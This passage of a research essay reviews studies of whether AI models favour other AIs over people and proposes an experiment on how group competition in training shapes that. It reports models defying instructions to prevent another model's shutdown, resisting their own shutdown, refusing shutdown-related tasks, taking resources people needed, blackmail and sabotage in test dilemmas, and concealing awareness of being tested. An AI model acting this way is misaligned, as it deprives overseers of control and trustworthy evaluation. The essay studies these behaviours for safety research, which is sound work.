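Models chose GPT-4's passage about 20 points less often once they knew that an AI had written it, whereas loyalty to other AIs should have made them choose it more often. Between the correct and the reversed labels, the models' choices shifted by 34.3 points in favour of the passage labelled as human work, compared with 13.7 points for people. The original labels named a famous writer and a piece of software, but the pattern was much the same with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI was described as "award-winning". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points.

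Haverals and Martin suggest that models have absorbed people's prejudice against machine-made art. This is strong evidence that the taste for AI prose is about style. It is weaker evidence about α and γ, because a model could have a low opinion of AI writing and still care more about AIs than about people. The taste also has limits, since without labels the models had no preference for GPT-4's passages when the task was to imitate a literary style.

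### Putting a price on welfare

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked about welfare directly. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes many times and looked for the set of values that best explained the choices. For N units of some good X, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers estimated separately for each good. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds the same amount of value. Two curves then give an exchange rate. The number of units of X that the model values as much as one unit of Y is

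N = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a_X)

On this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Taken at face value, this result means α is larger than γ, at least for those people.

The exchange rate grows exponentially with the difference between the two values of b. A difference of 0.7 times a makes one unit of Y worth about two of X, and a difference of 2.3 times a makes it worth about ten. Modest differences in the fitted values can therefore look like extreme contempt for someone.

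The rates also depend on how researchers word the questions and whether models reason before answering. When one critic reworded the questions, GPT-4o's preferences between people of different nationalities and religions became much weaker. In the online discussion *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika says that letting models reason first brings the rates much closer to 1, and suggests that the original rates may reflect snap judgements. These checks mostly concerned preferences between groups of people, so they don't establish how much the preference for AIs would shrink, but they cast doubt on the method that produced both results.

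Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something like kin selection, citing Hendrycks's prediction. They described outcomes in which AIs more or less similar to the model became more numerous, and scored each outcome by multiplying the similarity by the increase in numbers. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 in some models. The researchers call this part of the work preliminary. A model might prefer high-scoring outcomes because it expects similar assistants to be useful to people, rather than because it favours its kin.

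These answers have no consequences for anyone, so they may be a poor guide to how the models behave. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that seven newer models also had consistent preferences about countries, policies, religions and animals. Values fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94 percent of its other choices on average. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior.

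In the simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the agents' own survival was at stake. They could use a permitted resource, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that people critically needed. Some of the 11 models behaved ethically throughout, some exploited the forbidden resource, and others changed with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. An agent that secures its own survival by taking what people need puts little weight on people, but it may put just as little on other AIs, so selfishness (α = γ = 0) is enough to explain its behavior.

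### Acting to protect other models

The most striking evidence that models are loyal to each other comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026). Eight leading models were given tasks that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. To prevent the shutdown, all eight sometimes acted against their instructions, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative in the past, in up to 99 percent of cases, but they also did so when it had been uncooperative. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

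Potter and colleagues don't know why AI models protect other models from shutdown. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, their paper's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The explanation about harm fits Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior, since it openly refused to complete tasks involving another model's shutdown and called the shutdown unethical. It also fits with the fact that Anthropic, which developed Claude, tells its models that it will try to preserve the weights of retired ones.

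Role-play is also plausible, because the scenarios were set at a fictional company and described how well the two models had worked together. Prompts that stress the importance of reaching a goal are a less likely cause. Google DeepMind researchers had traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown to such prompts, but Dawn Song, who led the new research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

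None of this shows whether the models were protecting AIs in particular. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, tested this by changing the scenario so that a human employee would lose their job, instead of a model being threatened. The four models tested did not differ significantly in how much they protected the employee and the AI. If they favored other AIs, they should have protected the AI more.

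The comparison is inexact because a model might regard a shutdown as worse than a dismissal, in which case equal protection would mean more concern for the person. With at most 100 runs in each condition, a difference of 10 percentage points could also go undetected. The amount of protection varied with the set-up. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and Potter and colleagues got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again.

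Still, the replication is better evidence about loyalty than the original experiment, which had no human for comparison. It suggests that the models were reluctant to harm a colleague, human or AI, and sometimes disregarded their instructions as a result. Developers would have to worry about such disobedience even if α and γ were equal. But each test put only one colleague at risk, so equal protection doesn't show whom a model would save if it could save only one.

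## How an inherited limit on scope could be tested

Competition between groups can limit the scope of an AI's values only if what the AI learns from it persists in new situations. Several studies have tested whether altruism, cooperation or good conduct carries over between settings. Their designs are useful, but none varied whether groups competed during training.

### What carries over from training

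In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents learn altruism by observing people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant controlled a chef and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible, for 10 points each. A second chef, secretly a computer program, had to walk much farther for onions. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, which helped the other chef but took time. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

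The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what reward would explain the behaviour it observes. Relative to a weight of 1 on a player's own resources, the weight on the other player's resources was 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the reward learned from White participants. Agents trained on these rewards still differed in this way in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

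Oliveira and colleagues also tested the agents on a task unrelated to cooking. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent, and running out of money carried a penalty. The agent with the larger weight donated more often. However, the researchers had classed both onions and money by hand as "resources" and copied the weights from the cooking game to the donation game. The test therefore shows that an agent with a larger weight gives more, but not that it would recognise a new situation as calling for the same value. The participants also earned a fixed fee, so they lost only points by helping. Because the other chef belonged to no group, the learned weight is neither an α nor a γ, but the same method could estimate both if participants met insiders and outsiders.

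Two contests tested agents with unfamiliar partners. In the first, 23 teams entered agents in Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later compared the scores with the social abilities each scenario required. The top-scoring entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring agents were better at cooperating. The winning team had written fixed rules for particular games. An agent can therefore score highly in a cooperation contest without having a general tendency to cooperate.

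The second contest, Concordia, used language models. Each of 25 teams wrote code around the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The resulting agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. In some tests they were in the majority, and in others they were visitors among agents with different habits. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly did better than a simple baseline. Several participants had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored their agents to those.

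The best Concordia agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasiveness, which is just as useful to an agent that cares about nobody else. The teams also couldn't change the model's parameters, so the contest doesn't show how training affects values.

In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did include competition in training. Their agents learned alongside teammates and opponents, then met unfamiliar ones in new tasks. But the agents still competed against the opponents in the test, and the researchers measured the agents' performance, not how much weight they gave to others' success.

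Good conduct can carry over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

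Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent. The advice also improved the model's conduct in broader audits, which the test-like dilemmas did not.

The model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct apparently depended on the Claude character. An agent that learned to care about outsiders in one role might likewise stop caring about them in another.

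Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can improve results on one test and leave audit results unchanged. We therefore can't assume that favouritism learned in competition would persist after the competition ended, or that it would disappear.

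### A proposed experiment

A more direct test would train otherwise identical agents with and without rival groups. The experiment outlined here is a proposal.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) provides a precedent for varying which other agents an agent trains with. The researchers trained populations of 16 agents in a prisoner's dilemma in which agents chose their partners. In each population, eight agents were of one type, such as selfish, kind or aggressive, and the other eight were one of each remaining type. The researchers ran each of the nine mixtures 20 times. Cooperation reached about 70 percent when the most common type was kind or wanted to maximise the joint payoff. But the researchers gave each agent its moral type in advance and did not divide the agents into groups.

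The proposed experiment would have six versions, one for each combination of outsiders (absent, rivals or trading partners) and how the program would score agents (individually or by group). Every version would train copies of the same small language model for the same length of time.

Each population would have ten groups of four agents that grow crops. Maintaining the group's irrigation would take time from an agent's own harvest but help all four members, so every group would face a social dilemma. The three kinds of outsiders would work as follows:

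| Outsiders | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Absent | Each group has its own water and never meets another group |
| Rivals | Two groups draw on one limited supply, and either can block the other's channel |
| Trading partners | Two groups grow different crops, which are worth more after an exchange |

The program would make the water supply fluctuate as much when outsiders are absent as when rivals draw on it. Otherwise, an effect of scarcity could be mistaken for an effect of rivalry.

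Under individual scoring, an agent would learn from its own harvest, and the program would regularly replace the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Under group scoring, an agent would learn from its group's average harvest, and the program would replace whole groups. The program would never score a group by its lead over another, because that would itself reward harming the other group.

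Agents in the same population influence each other, so each population would count as one observation. With twenty populations for each of the six versions, the experiment would need 120 populations and 4,800 agents. If γ varied between populations of the same version with a standard deviation of 0.2, the researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 in average γ between two versions.

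### Measuring the two weights

After training, the researchers would freeze the agents' parameters to prevent further learning. They would present each choice in a new conversation, because a custom an agent has just observed can be mistaken for a value. The recipient would be a new member of the agent's own group, a member of a group it had dealt with in training, an AI from a group it had never encountered, or a person, who would receive real money.

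The agents would also need something to lose. During training, they could learn that they need computing time to finish their work. In the test, helping others would require giving up some of that time while they still had their own task to complete. To check that the agents had a real stake in the time, the researchers could also ask them to give it up when nobody would benefit. If they did so just as readily, they would not have a real stake in it.

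Each choice would affect only the agent and one recipient, so the researchers could measure α and γ separately. To measure α, they would find the most that an agent gives up for an insider to gain 10 units. If it gives up at most 4 units, its α is 0.4. They would measure γ the same way, with an outsider as the recipient. An agent that gives up nothing for the outsider could be indifferent or hostile, so the researchers would also let it give up units to make the outsider lose 10. If it gives up at most 2 units, its γ is −0.2. If it gives up none, its γ is about zero.

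A single γ might not describe both helping and harming. In Weisel and Böhm's experiments, more people withheld help that would have cost them nothing from outsiders than harmed them, and models trained on human writing may behave similarly. Researchers testing a model should therefore report results for helping and harming separately.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Three hypotheses make different predictions. If agents inherit a limit on scope, the weight they give each kind of recipient depends on how training rewarded their treatment of that kind. If they acquire a general habit, what they learn with one kind of recipient extends to all. If they learn only a strategy, they stop using it when it is no longer rewarded, and their original values reappear.

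The table gives α and then γ for outsiders the agents had never met. All the numbers are invented for illustration, with α and γ both set to 0.2 for the original model.

| Outsiders in training | Scoring | Inherited limit | General habit | Strategy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | individual | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Rivals | individual | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Trading partners | individual | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
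| Absent | group | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Rivals | group | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Trading partners | group | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The inherited-limit column follows from what raises an agent's score in each version. Under individual scoring, maintaining the irrigation lowers an agent's score, so α falls to zero. An agent also has little reason to block a rival's channel, because doing so takes time and its teammates share the extra water. Under group scoring, all the extra water counts toward the score, and γ can become negative. Trade rewards agents for treating outsiders well, which raises γ under either kind of scoring. When outsiders are absent, γ stays at 0.2, though it could drift in a real experiment.

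The most informative comparison under group scoring is between the version with absent outsiders and the version with rivals. If agents inherit a limit, the gap between α and γ grows from 0.3 with absent outsiders to 0.7 with rivals. Under the other two hypotheses, there is no gap in either version. A gap in the rival version alone would be weak evidence of an inherited limit, because rewarding agents for helping their group can raise α without changing γ.

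The same comparison could help test Choi and Bowles's idea that altruism and hostility support each other. In the table, α is assumed to be 0.5 with or without rivals. If it were instead 0.7 with rivals and 0.5 without them, rivalry would have strengthened altruism as well as limiting its scope. If γ fell only to zero, rivalry would have produced neglect but not hostility.

Comparing how an agent treats different recipients would show how far any limit extends. If it is hostile to its former rivals but treats new groups as generously as the original model does, it has learned only to treat those rivals as enemies. An agent that neglects every outsider, including people, has acquired a more general and more dangerous disposition.

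Real results could partly match more than one column. For example, Radke and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with other teams only in some conditions.

### Controls

The researchers would need several controls, each of which prevents a particular error:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A real stake | Counting free gestures as concern for others |
| Some choices with group names hidden and recipients renamed | Attributing to group membership an effect of something else, such as the order of the recipients |
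| A history in which everyone treated both groups alike | Mistaking imitation of recent conduct for a trained preference |
| Varied wording, names and roles | Mistaking the effect of one prompt for a lasting value |
| Choices that the agent does not recognise as tests | Mistaking good conduct under observation for its usual conduct |
| A comparison model without the competitive training | Crediting competition with values that come from human writing or from extra training of any kind |

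In Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, the first two controls made a large difference, and the second almost eliminated favouritism in most models. If favouritism persisted under that control in the proposed experiment, the agents would be responding to a clue the researchers had overlooked.

The experiment needs two comparison models, the original model and one that would do the same farm work alone for as long as the others trained. A difference from the original could come from any further training, but a difference from the model trained alone must have something to do with the other agents.

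All the models also need the same earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. Repeating the experiment with a second starting model would show whether the effect of competition depends on this earlier training.

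The hardest control is keeping agents from recognising the tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before anyone published the dilemmas, so the models could not have been familiar with them, though they might still have suspected they were being tested. Researchers could make the choices look like ordinary work, for example by asking an agent to divide spare computing time among several jobs, one of which belongs to an outsider.

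An agent's silence about being tested does not prove that this has worked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

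Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity while it works. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. In the proposed experiment, researchers could use steering to weaken an agent's belief that it is in a test. If the agent then became less generous to outsiders, its earlier choices would have overstated γ.

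### Telling a value from a strategy

Even with these controls, behaviour may not be enough to tell whether an agent cares about outsiders or expects to gain from helping them. Suppose that an agent can give up c units for an outsider to gain b units, and thinks there is a probability p that the outsider will later return r units. The agent will help if

γ·b + p·r > c

Suppose an agent can help an outsider by giving up one unit (c = 1). If it gives no weight to the outsider's welfare (γ = 0) but would get 20 units back should the outsider return the help (r = 20), it will help whenever it thinks the chance of that is above 5 percent. An agent that expects nothing back will give up the same unit for the same outsider if the outsider gains 10 units (b = 10) and the agent's weight on that gain, γ, is above 0.1.

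Researchers could vary b while holding constant what the agent could receive in return. If the agent helps more readily when the outsider gains more, this suggests a positive γ. But the agent may assume that someone who gains more will also give more back. The researchers could state that the recipient will never know who helped, but the agent may not believe them, or it may have learned in training that generosity is usually rewarded and follow that rule without estimating any probability.

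The same problem affects hostility. An agent that accepts a loss to block a former rival's channel may want the rival to lose, or it may expect the competition to resume and want to start ahead.

An agent's written reasoning could help, since an agent that writes "they might repay me" has revealed its strategy. Lindsey expects such evidence to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

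Researchers may therefore need to examine the model's internal activity. They could generate descriptions of it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, and check whether these mention repayment when an agent helps an outsider. But the training for that method rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activity, and doesn't directly reward accuracy, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

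Researchers could also compare the agents trained with rivals to those trained without outsiders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron (a small computing unit in a neural network) of a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the additional training had introduced. In the proposed experiment, researchers could look for neurons that changed only in agents trained with rivals and that respond when a recipient is an outsider.

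An agent that exploits outsiders also has to predict their losses, so finding such neurons would not establish what the agent values. The researchers would need to change the activity that represents an outsider's loss and see whether the agent's choices change too. Making the loss seem larger should make the agent more willing to cause it if γ is negative, and less willing if γ is positive, even when no repayment is possible. If the agent responds only to changes in how likely repayment seems, it is following a strategy.

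The same methods could reveal whether a later correction had worked. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the techniques they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. Training a competitive agent to treat outsiders fairly might likewise only hide its hostility, which could return in situations the correction didn't cover.

### From small agents to larger ones

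Training thousands of agents is practical only with small models, and the results might not hold for larger ones. There is some evidence that the effects of training can carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those methods were designed to correct known faults, and a limit on scope that arises as a side effect of competition might depend differently on model size.

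Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Later Claude models improved when Anthropic used the same techniques, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the techniques work at different scales.

Larger models could be more or less parochial after the same training. A small model may keep treating outsiders as rivals because it doesn't detect that the competition has ended. A larger one may detect this and return to its earlier conduct, so that its measured γ recovers. But it may also be better at detecting the tests and hiding its remaining hostility. Size can even reverse the direction of favouritism, as it did when Chen's models chose between a stingy insider and a generous outsider.

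Researchers could begin with simple neural networks not trained on human writing. These would show whether competition alone can limit scope, although an agent whose world contains only a few crops and channels can't show much about how an AI would treat people. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with language models of three sizes, each about four times larger than the last. If the gap between α and γ stayed about the same across the three sizes, they could be more confident that a somewhat larger model would have a similar gap. If the gap shrank or changed sign, they would need to test the larger model itself.
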